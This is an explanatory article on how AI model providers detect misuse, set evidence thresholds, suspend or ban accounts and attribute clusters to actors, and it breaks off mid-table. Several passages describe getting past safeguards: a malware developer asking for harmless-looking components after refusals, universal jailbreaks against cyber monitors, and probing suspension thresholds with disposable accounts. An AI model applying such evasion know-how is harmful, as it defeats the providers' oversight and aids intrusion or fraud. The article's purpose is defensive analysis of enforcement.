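# Account suspension by AI model providers in documented misuse cases

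## What account suspension is and where it sits among a provider's responses

Account suspension is when a provider cuts off an account's access to an AI model. The provider is the company that runs the model and sells or gives access to it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both suspend accounts that people use for influence operations (covert attempts to sway public opinion), scams or computer intrusion. They also suspend accounts for other reasons, such as unpaid bills. Some suspensions end when the customer fixes the problem, while a suspension with no end date is a ban.

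The effect of a suspension depends on the kind of account. An individual loses access to the app. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), the company may also delete the data in a terminated account, and it owes no refund on a subscription it ends over a violation. A business that uses the model through an API (the interface through which other software sends requests to a model) can no longer send those requests, and anything it has built on them stops working. A provider may also close one service and leave the rest open.

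A suspension applies only to one company's service and does not affect text or code that the model has already produced. For some people who misuse AI, that service is only one of several tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes people and groups behind misuse campaigns who combined AI with websites and social media accounts, and who sometimes used different AI models at different points in their work.

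### Providers, operators and end users

Suppose a software company sells online shops an assistant that runs on a provider's API and answers questions about late parcels. When a shopper types a question, the company's software adds its own instructions, sends everything to the provider, and passes the model's answer back to the shopper. The software company is the operator, which holds the account and pays the bill. The shopper is an end user, who may not know which model wrote the answer. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* calls the operator the "Customer" and the shoppers its "Users", and makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account.

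Suppose one visitor discovers that the assistant will also write phishing messages. The provider receives those requests under the operator's account, mixed in with thousands of questions about parcels. Closing the account would take the assistant away from every shop, but doing nothing would let the phishing continue. An actor may also hold an API account directly or use the provider's own app, with no innocent business in between. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers all of these people because it applies to anyone who submits inputs, including the end users of other companies' products and customers who come through cloud services or resellers.

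### The ladder of responses

A provider's narrowest response is to refuse or block a single request. The model declines or a filter stops the output, and the user keeps the account. This prevents one instance of harm, unless the user rephrases the request. It also blocks people whose legitimate work resembles misuse, such as a security tester who needs working attack code. Anthropic does not take a block alone to indicate a violation, and people in security and the life sciences can apply for adjusted safeguards through its verification programs.

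Providers can warn or throttle an account without closing it. Warnings suit users who misread the rules, but they also alert determined actors that the provider has noticed them. Throttling limits how much or how fast an account can send. This hampers spam and automated scanning but has little effect on someone who needs a single good answer, and it is likely to hurt heavy users with legitimate workloads.

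Blocking only the phishing visitor would be the proportionate response, since the shops would keep their assistant. This works only if somebody can tell that visitor from the other shoppers, for instance through a safety identifier, a code that the operator attaches to each request in place of a name. Under OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement with businesses, OpenAI may first ask the operator to suspend an end user's account, and may suspend it itself only if the operator fails to act promptly. People who share a login with the offender also lose access.

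Suspending a whole account or organisation stops everything that passes through it. If the account belongs to an individual, this usually affects only the person who misused it. If it belongs to an operator, many users who did nothing wrong can lose access too, and under its commercial terms Anthropic may suspend a customer because "any User" is in breach. Suspension can also penalise the wrong party when an intruder misuses a stolen API key, since the key's owner loses the service.

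Banning one account does little to stop an actor who has twenty. Providers therefore ban clusters, which are sets of accounts they judge to be run by the same actor. A cluster ban removes all the accounts the provider has found at once, so the actor can't switch from one to another. Unlike a ban on a single account, it depends on the inference that the accounts belong together. When that inference is wrong, the provider also bans someone who only shared a network address or a habit of phrasing with the actor.

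A provider can exclude a country or a class of owners without any evidence of misconduct. Anthropic does not offer its services in certain regions, and its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the exclusion to companies under majority ownership from those regions, wherever they operate. Such a rule can keep out actors whom nobody has yet caught, but it also excludes every student and ordinary business in the group. Companies can also get around it. Anthropic said it extended the rule because companies from restricted regions kept gaining access through subsidiaries elsewhere.

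The most severe response is to withdraw the model, which ends both misuse and legitimate use on the provider's service. OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve a general right to discontinue services. Under its *Terms of Use* (2026), OpenAI gives advance notice and refunds prepaid, unused services. Anthropic says only that it will try to give reasonable notice, and that it may give none in urgent situations such as preventing abuse.

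Suspension is the main response to organised misuse because milder measures leave the actor free to try again, and broader ones mainly affect people who have done nothing wrong. A provider can still suspend an account immediately. Anthropic's policy, for example, lists warning, throttling, limiting, suspending and terminating as alternatives, with no requirement to try the milder ones first.

### The contractual power to suspend

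A provider can suspend an account without a court order because its power to do so comes from the contract the customer accepted. That contract usually has three parts: a usage policy that lists prohibited uses of the model, terms of service that set out what the provider may do about a breach, and supported-region rules that determine who may be a customer. Anthropic's consumer and commercial terms both require compliance with its usage and region policies, so breaking either policy also breaks the contract.

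Anthropic's usage policy prohibits malware, phishing, scams and networks of fake personas, among other things. Its rules on account behaviour matter just as much for suspensions. They forbid users from coordinating malicious activity across several accounts, using another account to get around a ban, or giving a banned person access. A provider can therefore act on how someone runs a set of accounts even when each request looks harmless on its own.

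Anthropic revised this policy in October 2026, effective 12 November. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* reported that the company combined its scattered rules on deceptive campaigns into one section covering both political and commercial deception.

The wording of the enforcement clause deserves attention too. Under the revised policy Anthropic may act if it "suspects" a violation. An earlier version, which the document-tracking service ConductAtlas preserves, had the company acting if it "learned" of one. On paper that is a lower bar, though whether Anthropic's practice has changed with it is another matter. The main contracts differ on the same point, and on what happens next:

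| Contract | Ground for suspension | Notice | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer terms | Anthropic "believes" that the user breached the terms, or the law requires it | None required | Appeal |
| Anthropic, commercial terms | Anthropic "reasonably believes or determines" that the customer or any of its users is in breach, among other grounds | Reasonable efforts at written notice | Access resumes after a cure, where one is possible |
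| OpenAI, consumer terms outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK | OpenAI "determines" that there was a breach, that the law requires it, or that the use could cause risk or harm | None specified for these grounds | Appeal to the support team |
| OpenAI, services agreement of May 2025 | The customer violates the agreement or policies, the law requires it, or there is a security emergency | Reasonable efforts, but none where OpenAI reasonably needs to act at once | OpenAI cooperates to restore access once it verifies the fix |

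These powers are wide because OpenAI itself determines whether a ground for suspension is met, and its third consumer ground, a use that could cause risk or harm to anyone, does not require a breach of the rules. Business customers get somewhat more protection. OpenAI promises them reasonable efforts to limit a suspension to what the security emergency requires. Anthropic promises to restore service after a cure but accepts no liability for losses in the meantime, so the operator in the parcel example would bear the losses from a mistaken suspension. Since the commercial terms also incorporate the usage policy, an Anthropic business customer's contract will contain both "reasonably believes" and "suspects" from November.

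The contract permits suspension on very little evidence, so a provider's staff can seldom use it to decide whether they have enough. Any stricter standard has to come from the provider's own procedures.

### Automated enforcement and investigations

Public discussion tends to conflate two activities that end in closed accounts. One is mass enforcement, in which software looks for signs of a breach across the whole service and accounts are closed in large numbers. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That is roughly 63,000 a day, too many for human investigators to have studied each one. The company does not break the figure down by method or reason, so the automated share can only be inferred from the scale. The figure is also not a count of criminals, because Anthropic takes action over breaches of its terms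 and its region policy as well.

The other activity, investigation, is slow. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes the steps. Investigators receive a lead from detection tools, the enforcement team, outside intelligence partners or public sources. They review what the actor was doing and how, and work out who is behind it where the evidence allows. Anthropic then bans the accounts involved, uses the findings to improve its policies and its classifiers (programs that sort content or behaviour into categories), and shares what it has learned when it considers that relevant.

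This second stream is much smaller. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025) puts OpenAI's total at over 40 networks disrupted and reported since February 2024, or about two a month. A single case can involve only a few accounts. In September 2026, Anthropic reported blocking four accounts that belonged to staff and contractors of Russian state media, according to The Insider's *Anthropic запретила грубое общение с ИИ Claude*. But a few accounts can produce a lot of activity. Business Today reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had banned Iran-origin accounts linked to an operation it named "Bogus Bylines", which pitched articles to online publications under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under those names, across roughly a dozen outlets.

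Neither figure measures how much misuse there is. The millions include accounts closed for reasons unrelated to organised campaigns, and the forty-odd networks are those that one company found, investigated and decided to publish. The two figures also cannot be compared as a ratio, because each network may hold many accounts.

The two streams also go wrong in different ways. Mass enforcement can close an ordinary person's account before anyone has reviewed it. An investigation involves closer reading, but a mistake there can link a bystander to a hostile campaign or publicly attribute the campaign to the wrong government. Automated detection gives investigators leads, and their findings feed back into it.

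### The origin of threat reports

OpenAI first publicly reported cases it had investigated on 14 February 2024, in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024). Working with Microsoft's threat intelligence team, it had terminated accounts associated with five groups: two affiliated with China and one each with Iran, North Korea and Russia. The Russia-affiliated group, which the companies called Forest Blizzard, had mostly researched satellite communication and radar imaging. The North Korea-affiliated group, Emerald Sleet, had looked for defence experts in the Asia-Pacific region and drafted content that could be used in phishing. OpenAI judged that its early-2024 models gave such groups only "limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious cyber work. It described each group in a line or two and did not state how many accounts it had closed. Microsoft published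 further technical detail the same day.

Three months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) extended the practice from intrusion to propaganda. Later reports also covered scams, and by October 2025 Nimmo and colleagues were presenting case studies from the past quarter. Anthropic now publishes regular threat reports too. This reporting has been selective from the start. In that first post, OpenAI said it would inform the public about state-affiliated misuse "when warranted", and the company decides when that is.

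## Deciding how much evidence triggers action

The contracts do not specify how much evidence a provider needs before it acts. The provider's detection systems and the instructions its reviewers follow determine that standard, and providers publish only part of either. OpenAI describes its process in some detail in its system cards, which are released with new models and report their testing and safeguards. Those descriptions mainly cover biological and chemical weapons and computer intrusion. Much less is public about how providers detect scams or influence operations.

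### From a single request to an account review

Automated screening of each request comes first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tiers. The first is a fast classifier that checks every conversation only for whether it concerns biology or cybersecurity, not for whether it is harmful. A student's homework on viruses therefore reaches the second tier, as does a request for help growing a dangerous one. The second tier is a slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. It compares the response with a written taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it falls into a high-risk category. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that monitor the model's activations, the numerical patterns inside the network as it generates an answer. If the patterns suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check runs.

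A pause or a block is weak evidence that the person has violated a policy. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a notice that an extra check is running does not by itself mean the company has found a violation.

A provider can see signals about an account from outside the conversation, such as login location, payment method, and the number and timing of requests. Location alone can justify a ban, since Anthropic lists account creation from an unsupported location among its grounds. Payment method and request volume are seldom enough on their own. A prepaid card may belong to a fraudster or to a teenager without a bank account, and a jump from fifty requests a day to fifty thousand may come from a scam or a successful product launch. In its card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI refers to "a variety of signals" for judging an account's potential for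 misuse and the user's apparent intent, but does not list them.

The provider next counts how often a customer makes high-risk requests. OpenAI tells API customers that it sorts requests to GPT-5 into risk thresholds. An organisation that repeatedly reaches the high thresholds receives an error and a warning email, and it loses access to the model if such requests continue beyond a set period, usually seven days.

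OpenAI says that accounts crossing defined risk thresholds may go to deeper automated review and, "in certain cases", to manual review. Under that wording, OpenAI could suspend an account without anyone having read its conversations.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports a test in which the company sent two days of traffic from red-teamers, specialists it had asked to attack its biological safeguards, through its enforcement process. Every red-teamer active in those two days was queued for human review, and staff banned them all. This is good evidence that the process can catch persistent attackers. The test didn't measure how many legitimate users would also have been queued, because everyone in it was an attacker. The red-teamers also had no obvious reason to spread their work thinly or wait a week between attempts, as a careful attacker might.

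### Why patterns count for more than single exchanges

Nimmo and colleagues explain OpenAI's preference for patterns by the "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on context, such as translating a text, changing some code or building a website. A meaningful share of the threat activity they see involves such requests. If OpenAI acted on each one in isolation, it would disrupt many ordinary users, and if it ignored them all, it would miss much of what organised actors do.

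One of their cases shows the difficulty. A Russian-speaking malware developer was refused when asking outright for malicious software, so the developer asked for components instead, such as code to read a browser's saved credentials or a script to upload files through a Telegram bot. Someone building a password manager or a backup tool could want either. The sequence was suspicious because the developer returned to the same code across several conversations, which the investigators took as a sign of continuing development rather than occasional testing. The investigators had also seen the people behind the accounts post evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for Russian-speaking criminal groups, which a classifier that reads requests could not have detected.

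According to the threat model for Astra, a user can combine steps that OpenAI would permit individually into something harmful, spreading them across sessions, accounts, products and tools. OpenAI therefore assesses cyber risk at the level of the whole operation.

Providers also benefit when misuse takes many exchanges, because each one gives the monitor another chance to detect it. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI argues that meaningful help with an intrusion takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges. For biological weapons, OpenAI expected an actor to need weeks or months of probing. If a monitor catches only 30% of harmful requests and its misses are independent, it will catch at least one of ten harmful requests about 97% of the time.

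False flags accumulate in the same way, though. If the monitor wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand, someone who sends a thousand harmless requests has a 63% chance of at least one flag, and an operator who sends a million will get about a thousand flags. A rule that acted on a single flag would mostly pick out heavy users.

This arithmetic affects how Anthropic treats API customers, because Anthropic links their warnings to "ongoing thresholds of violative behavior across their entire API account". The thresholds cover everything that passes through the operator's account, whoever typed it. For the company that sells parcel assistants, one shopper's phishing requests and another's attempts to write malware would count towards the same total.

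Counting violations across a whole account can reveal misuse that an actor has spread over many logins to one operator's product, and it gives operators a motive to police their own users. It also holds a business responsible for the actions of people it may not know. A large honest operator may reach a fixed number of violations before a small dishonest one does, but a threshold based on share of traffic can miss a small campaign within a large operator's account. Anthropic does not specify which measure it uses.

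OpenAI's safety identifiers offer a way to count by end user instead, and OpenAI can block the one identifier involved in a high-confidence violation. But OpenAI only recommends the identifiers, and the operator has to supply the same one separately for each API and session, or the user's history is split. The operator must also stop a blocked person from opening a new account with the operator's service. OpenAI can still cut off the whole organisation's access after repeated violations.

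### How often the monitors are right

A monitor's recall is the share of harmful material it catches, and its precision is the share of its flags that are correct. OpenAI has published recall for recent monitors, and in 2025 it published precision as well.

| System and year | Test material | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier for biology, ChatGPT agent, 2025 | Sample resembling ordinary traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
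| Reasoning monitor for biology, ChatGPT agent, 2025 | Deliberately hard cases | 83.8% | 64.7% |
| Both tiers together, biology, GPT-5.6, 2026 | Deliberately hard cases | 94.8% | Not given |
| Both tiers together, cybersecurity, GPT-5.6, 2026 | Deliberately hard cases | 80.6% | Not given |

The GPT-5.6 system missed about one in five of the hard cybersecurity cases. OpenAI built that test from borderline conversations in real traffic, synthetic examples, and cases from its investigators that it particularly wanted the system to find. Cruder attempts are probably easier to catch. The biology figures of 84% for 2025 and 95% for 2026 are not directly comparable, because the first covers one tier and the second covers the whole system, and the tests used different material.

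A fixed test set also doesn't show how well a monitor performs once actors adapt to it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, examined GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards over several rounds. In every round it found universal jailbreaks, methods that get past the safeguards for many different prohibited requests, often within hours. Its testers had help that ordinary attackers don't have, including access to the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones. The 80.6% is best read as recall against people who have not yet studied the monitor.

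The missing precision figures matter more for suspension, because a mistake closes an account instead of withholding one answer. In 2025 OpenAI explained that it had favoured recall over precision, and that its safeguards would therefore sometimes block safe uses. That trade is sensible for blocking answers but poor for suspending accounts. The 64.7% figure also came from material in which harmful and borderline cases were common. In ordinary traffic, where they are rare, the same monitor's flags would be correct much less often.

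No provider appears to publish an error rate for suspensions. The figures in the table cannot substitute for one, because a flag must pass further thresholds and reviews before it leads to a suspension. They also omit influence operations and most scams. Successful appeals reveal only mistakes that someone contested.

### Why an accurate detector can still accuse the wrong people

When malicious accounts are rare, even a fairly accurate detector can flag mostly legitimate ones. In a hypothetical example, a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, and malicious actors run 1,000 of them. Its detector catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones. It therefore flags 900 malicious accounts and 9,990 legitimate ones, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts are malicious.

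The detector flags 900 malicious accounts and 1% of the 999,000 legitimate ones, which is 9,990. About 8% of the 10,890 flagged accounts belong to malicious actors. A provider that suspended every flagged account would shut out about eleven legitimate customers for each malicious actor it caught. This happens even though the detector is right about 99% of legitimate customers, because the remaining 1% outnumber all the malicious actors.

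Now the provider adds a second signal, which flags 80% of malicious accounts and 2% of legitimate ones, and acts only on accounts that both signals flag. If the signals err independently, the provider acts on 720 malicious accounts, and the number of legitimate ones affected falls to about 200. Precision rises to 78%, but the number of malicious accounts missed grows from 100 to 280.

Everything hangs on that independence. Suppose the first signal is a classifier that looks for attack code, and the second is a sharp rise in the number of security-related requests. A professional tester who starts a new job sets off both, for the same reason. The second signal may then fire on a fifth or a half of the legitimate accounts that the first one flagged, and the result looks quite different:

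| Rule | Malicious accounts flagged | Legitimate accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal alone | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Both signals, independent errors | 720 | About 200 | 78% |
| Both signals, second repeats 20% of the first's false flags | 720 | 1,998 | 26% |
| Both signals, second repeats 50% of the first's false flags | 720 | 4,995 | 13% |

In the last two rows, the second signal still flags only 2% of legitimate accounts overall, so a provider that tested each signal separately would not notice a problem. It has to test the signals together, on accounts whose status it has established by other means.

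A second signal is useful when it comes from a different kind of source than the first. Nimmo and colleagues describe a group of accounts involved in phishing where, in at least one instance, the email address used to register with ChatGPT had reportedly also sent phishing messages, which a security tester's ordinary work would not explain. Human review may add little if the reviewer reads the same messages that triggered the classifier and can see its score.

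OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous biology requests separately from training its classifiers. It does this to "decorrelate" the safeguards, so that an attack that defeats one is less likely to defeat the other. This reduces missed misuse, but OpenAI gives no figures on whether the safeguards' false positives are also independent.

### A rule for the threshold

A precision of 78% may be ample for one decision and far too low for another, and decision theory offers a simple way to tell which. Let *p* be the probability, given all the evidence, that an account is engaged in misuse, C_wrong the harm from suspending a legitimate account, and C_missed the harm from leaving a malicious one open.

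If the provider suspends, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_wrong. If it leaves the account open, the expected cost is *p* × C_missed. Suspension is the cheaper choice when

*p* × C_missed > (1 − *p*) × C_wrong,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_missed).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so the units can be arbitrary. If C_missed is 9 and wrongly suspending an individual's account does 1 unit of harm, the threshold is 1/10, or 10%. Wrongly suspending an operator whose product serves many people might do 50 units of harm, which raises the threshold to 50/59, or about 85%.

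With the earlier detector, 8% of accounts flagged by the first signal alone are malicious, just short of the threshold for suspending an individual. Two independent signals raise the probability to 78%, which is well above that threshold but still below the one for suspending an operator.

More severe misuse lowers the threshold. If C_wrong is still 1 and missing a case of bulk advertising also counts as 1, the provider should suspend only when misuse is more likely than not. If the misuse is an attack on a hospital's network and missing it counts as 99, the threshold drops to 1%. A provider that followed the rule literally would then suspend everyone the first detector flagged, including the 9,990 who did nothing wrong.

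Some readers will distrust the rule for that reason, and they have a point. It adds up harms to different people as if they were interchangeable, and the average doesn't help a customer who loses a livelihood. The example also assumes that the provider has only two options. OpenAI lists several milder ones for accounts that its cyber monitors flag: extra monitoring, a more restrictive blocking configuration, an invitation to apply for verified access, or loss of the most advanced cyber capabilities. With Astra, the model can also apply a stricter boundary to an account that OpenAI considers higher risk, refusing most of the dual-use security work it would normally allow. Each of these measures harms a legitimate user less than suspension does, so each can have a lower threshold. A provider can restrict the hospital suspect at 1% and reserve suspension for stronger evidence.

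C_missed should include only harm that the suspension would prevent, which may be little if the actor can open another account within the hour or has a rival model ready. C_wrong depends on how easily the provider can undo a mistake, so the temporary revocation that OpenAI uses under its cyber safeguards can justify a lower threshold than a ban. A referral to the police needs a separate threshold. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot currently unblock an individual safety identifier, so a wrongly blocked end user has no simple way to regain access. This is a reason to require more certainty before blocking an identifier.

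Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said that it uses this formula, and no one can measure its inputs exactly, but it is still useful to a team writing a policy. The team can estimate *p* by drawing a random sample of accounts flagged by one combination of signals, investigating each thoroughly, and calculating the fraction that were really misusing the model. A monitor's recall, however high, cannot be used in place of this fraction.

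### When a tester and an intruder send the same request

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for developers, names penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), vulnerability research, large-scale scanning and malware analysis as techniques that serve defence and can also cause harm. For example, a security tester hired to break into a bank's network and an intruder targeting the same network may both ask a model to turn a known flaw into a working attack. Only the tester has the bank's permission, but this does not appear in the request, and the intruder can falsely claim to have it.

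Context helps somewhat in distinguishing defensive work from misuse. When OpenAI asked a panel of outside advisers where its safeguards might obstruct defenders, they recommended keeping much vulnerability research open if the user owned the system, the software was open source, or the work took place in a laboratory environment, provided the output was defensive, such as a reproduction of a crash or a test of a patch. An investigator can look for these signs in an account's history. Uploaded code from a public project suggests legitimate research, while a live address belonging to a company with no apparent connection to the user suggests misuse.

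OpenAI also reserves the right to act on dual-use work when it sees malicious intent or "a pattern of escalation toward harmful outcomes". Its cybersecurity example is repeated attempts at exploit chaining, which means combining several flaws into one attack. But a security tester's work can escalate in much the same way, from finding a flaw to proving that it works to seeing how far into the network it leads.

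Verified access is meant to supply the missing fact from outside the conversation. Under Trusted Access for Cyber, also called Daybreak access, organisations apply for their teams and individuals prove their identity. In return, they get help that the standard service refuses. OpenAI measured the difference for Astra under one such arrangement, Daybreak Blue. Astra's completion rate rose from 2.4% to 92% on tasks that involve writing a proof-of-concept exploit, and from 7.4% to 76.9% on authorised attack exercises. On a separate evaluation of arbitrary cyber requests, however, Astra fully completed only 3.5% even with Daybreak Blue.

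Going by the first of those figures, an unverified tester can get almost no help with writing exploits, however honest the work. For suspension decisions, though, verification matters mainly because it lowers the base rate of malicious accounts. In the invented example, one account in 1,000 was malicious, and a flag from the first detector raised the probability of misuse to 8%. Suppose that only one in 100,000 verified testers' accounts is malicious. The same flag would then raise the probability to only about 0.09%. The true figure would be lower, because testers set off such a detector far more often than the general public does. A provider that applied the same suspension threshold to flags in both groups would suspend verified testers for work it had approved them to do.

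Verification can fail if a criminal steals a verified account. OpenAI's threat model includes compromised trusted identities and work outside the approved scope, and the company continues to monitor verified users. Individual members must enable its Advanced Account Security before they can use Daybreak Blue.

People outside the programme may be worse off. As verified testers leave the general pool, exploit work by those who remain becomes stronger evidence of misuse. That inference is fair only if every legitimate tester can get verified. A student or an independent researcher may find this harder than a bank's security team does, and OpenAI is further restricting access in jurisdictions it considers high-risk. Reviewers should not treat the lack of verified status as a sign of guilt.

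### Whether thresholds should be secret

Providers tell customers roughly how enforcement proceeds but do not publish the exact thresholds. OpenAI says that users first receive an error, then a warning, and then lose access, but it does not say how many high-risk requests count as "repeatedly", and it warns that the criteria may change. Its public description of Astra's safeguards summarises an internal report and leaves out some details, including information that attackers could use.

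The argument for keeping the threshold secret is that actors would stay just below any limit they could see. If ten flagged requests a week led to suspension, a careful actor would send nine, or open a second account for the rest. Actors do adjust to what they learn about detection. Nimmo and colleagues describe a scam network that asked ChatGPT to leave out long dashes, or removed them by hand, after months of online discussion about them as a sign of AI writing.

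Safeguard testing gives this argument some support by analogy. The UK AI Security Institute received OpenAI's policy text and its monitors' reasoning in 2025, and OpenAI noted that this access made weaknesses easier to find than they would be for malicious users. But OpenAI also reports that four private firms that tested Astra with feedback on its blocking decisions found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. Inside knowledge seems to help an attacker most when the safeguard is already weak.

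The argument against undisclosed rules is that legitimate users cannot comply with them. OpenAI advises users whose requests are blocked to check the request against its policies and, if it is allowed, to try again with a narrower scope and without unnecessary exploit details. But repeated attempts at certain kinds of work are also among the grounds for enforcement. OpenAI does not explain how it distinguishes an honest second try from an attempt to probe its safeguards, so a tester has to guess whether following the advice risks enforcement.

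An operator that knew the provider's limit could set its own alarm below it and deal with a troublesome end user before the provider stepped in. Without that knowledge, it may first learn of the trouble from the provider's warning email, with perhaps seven days to find the cause. Nobody outside the provider can check whether two similar customers received the same treatment.

Keeping the suspension threshold secret also protects less than it seems to, because people who misuse models can test for it. Someone with thirty disposable accounts can push each a little further until the suspensions begin, which shows roughly where the limit is. An honest business can't risk losing its only account this way, so it may end up knowing less about the threshold than the people the threshold is meant to stop.

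Providers have good reason to keep their exact thresholds secret, along with the particular signals that feed them. They have much less reason to hide which kinds of conduct count, whether violations add up by end user or across the whole account, and how long a customer has to respond to a warning. Honest users mostly need to know these rules, which are of little use to a bad actor. OpenAI already publishes its usual seven-day response period, and it lets operators route warnings about a particular safety identifier to their own support staff, who can then act without knowing the exact threshold. Providers could also share the thresholds in confidence with an outside examiner. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute the exact wording of its monitors' policy in confidence, and it could do the same with its suspension thresholds.

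## Linking accounts and stating who is behind them

A detection threshold determines whether a provider acts on a single account. Organised misuse also raises the questions of whether several accounts belong to the same actor and who that actor is. Threat reports often don't separate these two questions because they present each case as a story with a culprit. The questions require different evidence, and a provider can be nearly sure of one answer while guessing at the other.

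### What each decision requires

A provider can suspend an account without knowing whose it is. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a user who drafted the specification for a Chinese anti-torpedo system. Anthropic could not tie the work to a specific organisation, but it banned the account because its policy forbids weapons design and it does not serve the user's region. It also banned an account that produced political tweets in batches of 50, meant to pass for spontaneous Kenyan opinion, although it did not learn who was behind them. In two cases of toxin research that could have served either medicine or weapons, Anthropic did not have to decide what the researchers intended, because it banned the accounts for getting around its regional restrictions.

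To ban a cluster of accounts, a provider needs evidence that they belong together. This evidence matters most for accounts with a clean record, because the provider could ban the others for their own visible violations. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a small freelance team in Russia that was building software for a swarm of attack drones. Eight of the nine had done only ordinary freelance work. In its weapons cases, Anthropic uses "disrupted" to mean that it banned every account it could link to the actor, which would include those eight. Anthropic could also have closed them because it does not serve Russia. For a similar team in France, the link would have been the only grounds for closing the eight accounts.

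Neither kind of ban requires the provider to identify who is behind the accounts. In a Chinese case that Anthropic tracks as GTG-14022, the company had high confidence that two groups of accounts belonged to the same actor, but only medium confidence that this actor was a contractor for government clients rather than a state body. If the contractor judgement is wrong, the bans are still justified and only the public description has to change.

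Publicly naming a state or company needs stronger evidence than suspending an account, because an accusation is harder to take back. Anthropic named a French advertising agency, LKM Company, as the source of about 70 fake news sites. In its biology cases, it withheld the names of institutions and countries. It did not claim that the scientists meant harm, and it feared that identifying them could put them at risk.

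Identity matters to a suspension when the rule concerns identity, as with Anthropic's exclusion of companies majority-owned from restricted regions. It can also make enforcement more thorough. Anthropic tries to trace networks of resold accounts to an organisation so that it can act against the whole network, because banning accounts individually would leave gaps. Investigators may therefore have good reason to look for a name before they need one, but bans shouldn't wait for it. The case file should record separately how sure the team is of the misconduct, the link between accounts and the identity.

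### Evidence for a link, and its innocent explanations

Users often describe their own operation in their prompts. Anthropic found that three Iranian influence operations had concealed themselves with VPNs (services that disguise a user's location) and foreign phone numbers, while the people running them repeatedly told Claude where they were and which institution they worked for. But a journalist, translator or researcher might paste in an operation's planning document to make sense of it. The account's later requests usually help distinguish these users from the operators, since someone studying a propaganda plan has little reason to ask for 50 comments that carry it out. Self-descriptions can also be false. The user with the anti-torpedo system posed as a manufacturer in the American defence sector, and the drone team claimed funding from Russia's defence ministry that Anthropic could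 not verify.

Shared infrastructure looks like more objective evidence. LKM's sites were presented as independent newsrooms, but they ran on one shared hosting deployment, and their domains were registered from France within ten weeks. Shared network addresses are much weaker evidence. Anthropic saw the same commercial VPN exit, where a VPN's traffic joins the open internet, in two Chinese surveillance cases, but many unrelated customers may use such an exit.

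A shared feature is strong evidence that one actor runs a set of accounts only if few unrelated accounts have it. Features that everyone in a country shares are weak evidence, even in combination. As a hypothetical example, suppose one actor's 20 accounts use a VPN exit along with 2,000 unrelated accounts. An account picked at random from that exit has a 1% chance of belonging to the actor. If all 20 accounts and half of the unrelated ones are used in Chinese, adding language as a criterion raises the chance only to 2%. If all 20 also use the same long, oddly worded template, and only one of the remaining 1,000 unrelated accounts does, adding the template as a criterion raises the chance to 95%.

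Two accounts that use the same unusual prompt template may belong to different people, because people share templates. According to Anthropic, a Chinese state security office turned its Claude workflow into a manual, and one influence actor was building a course to teach its methods. People who learned from the same material could then write matching prompts without knowing each other.

An account may not correspond to one person. In Anthropic's biology cases, one account was a reseller's relay that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Requests made with a stolen API key appear in the logs under the victim's account. A French-speaking hacktivist rotated stolen keys so that his or her traffic would blend in with the owners' own. Anthropic also reports that fraudulent accounts used by Alibaba carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The three companies shared a supplier, so an investigator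 who attributed all of that activity to one actor would have been wrong.

Matching posts on social media can show that a model's output was used outside the provider's service. Anthropic found one of Claude's texts word for word on the X account of Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet. An exact match of that length is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it doesn't show whether the user was an employee, a freelancer or someone whose work the outlet had copied. A match between two eight-word comments is very weak evidence. Timing can also help. LKM's sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other, but newspapers that take the same agency story can do this too, so Anthropic's evidence of invented journalists and common hosting also matters.

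Overlap with a known group can also mislead investigators, because others can copy a group's techniques once researchers publish them, sometimes to shift the blame. OpenAI's *Cyber threat actors* (2025) describes accounts whose techniques resembled those of a North Korean group called Velvet Chollima. Anthropic now considers technical sophistication an unreliable sign of who is behind an attack, partly because free attack frameworks give lone criminals methods that once required a team. Unrelated attackers are less likely to share an unpublished server or private code by accident.

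Tips from partners often start an investigation. The North Korean case began with a tip from a company that OpenAI did not name, and the Kenyan case with a tip from OpenAI to Anthropic. A partner can be wrong or can be repeating someone else's claim. If a provider bans an account on a partner's word and the partner then cites the ban as confirmation, they appear to be two separate sources but rely on the same evidence. Anthropic had stronger evidence in a case about a radio station in the Central African Republic, because the outside researchers who supplied the tip had independently confirmed the identities of those involved.

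### What the confidence words mean

Providers use words to say how confident they are in an attribution. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts that "likely originated" in China, and its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) uses the phrase "very likely originated". American intelligence analysts attach numbers to such words under Intelligence Community Directive 203, and British analysts do so with a "probability yardstick".

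| Wording | American standard | British yardstick | A provider's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 55–80% | 55–75% | OpenAI, on accounts from China |
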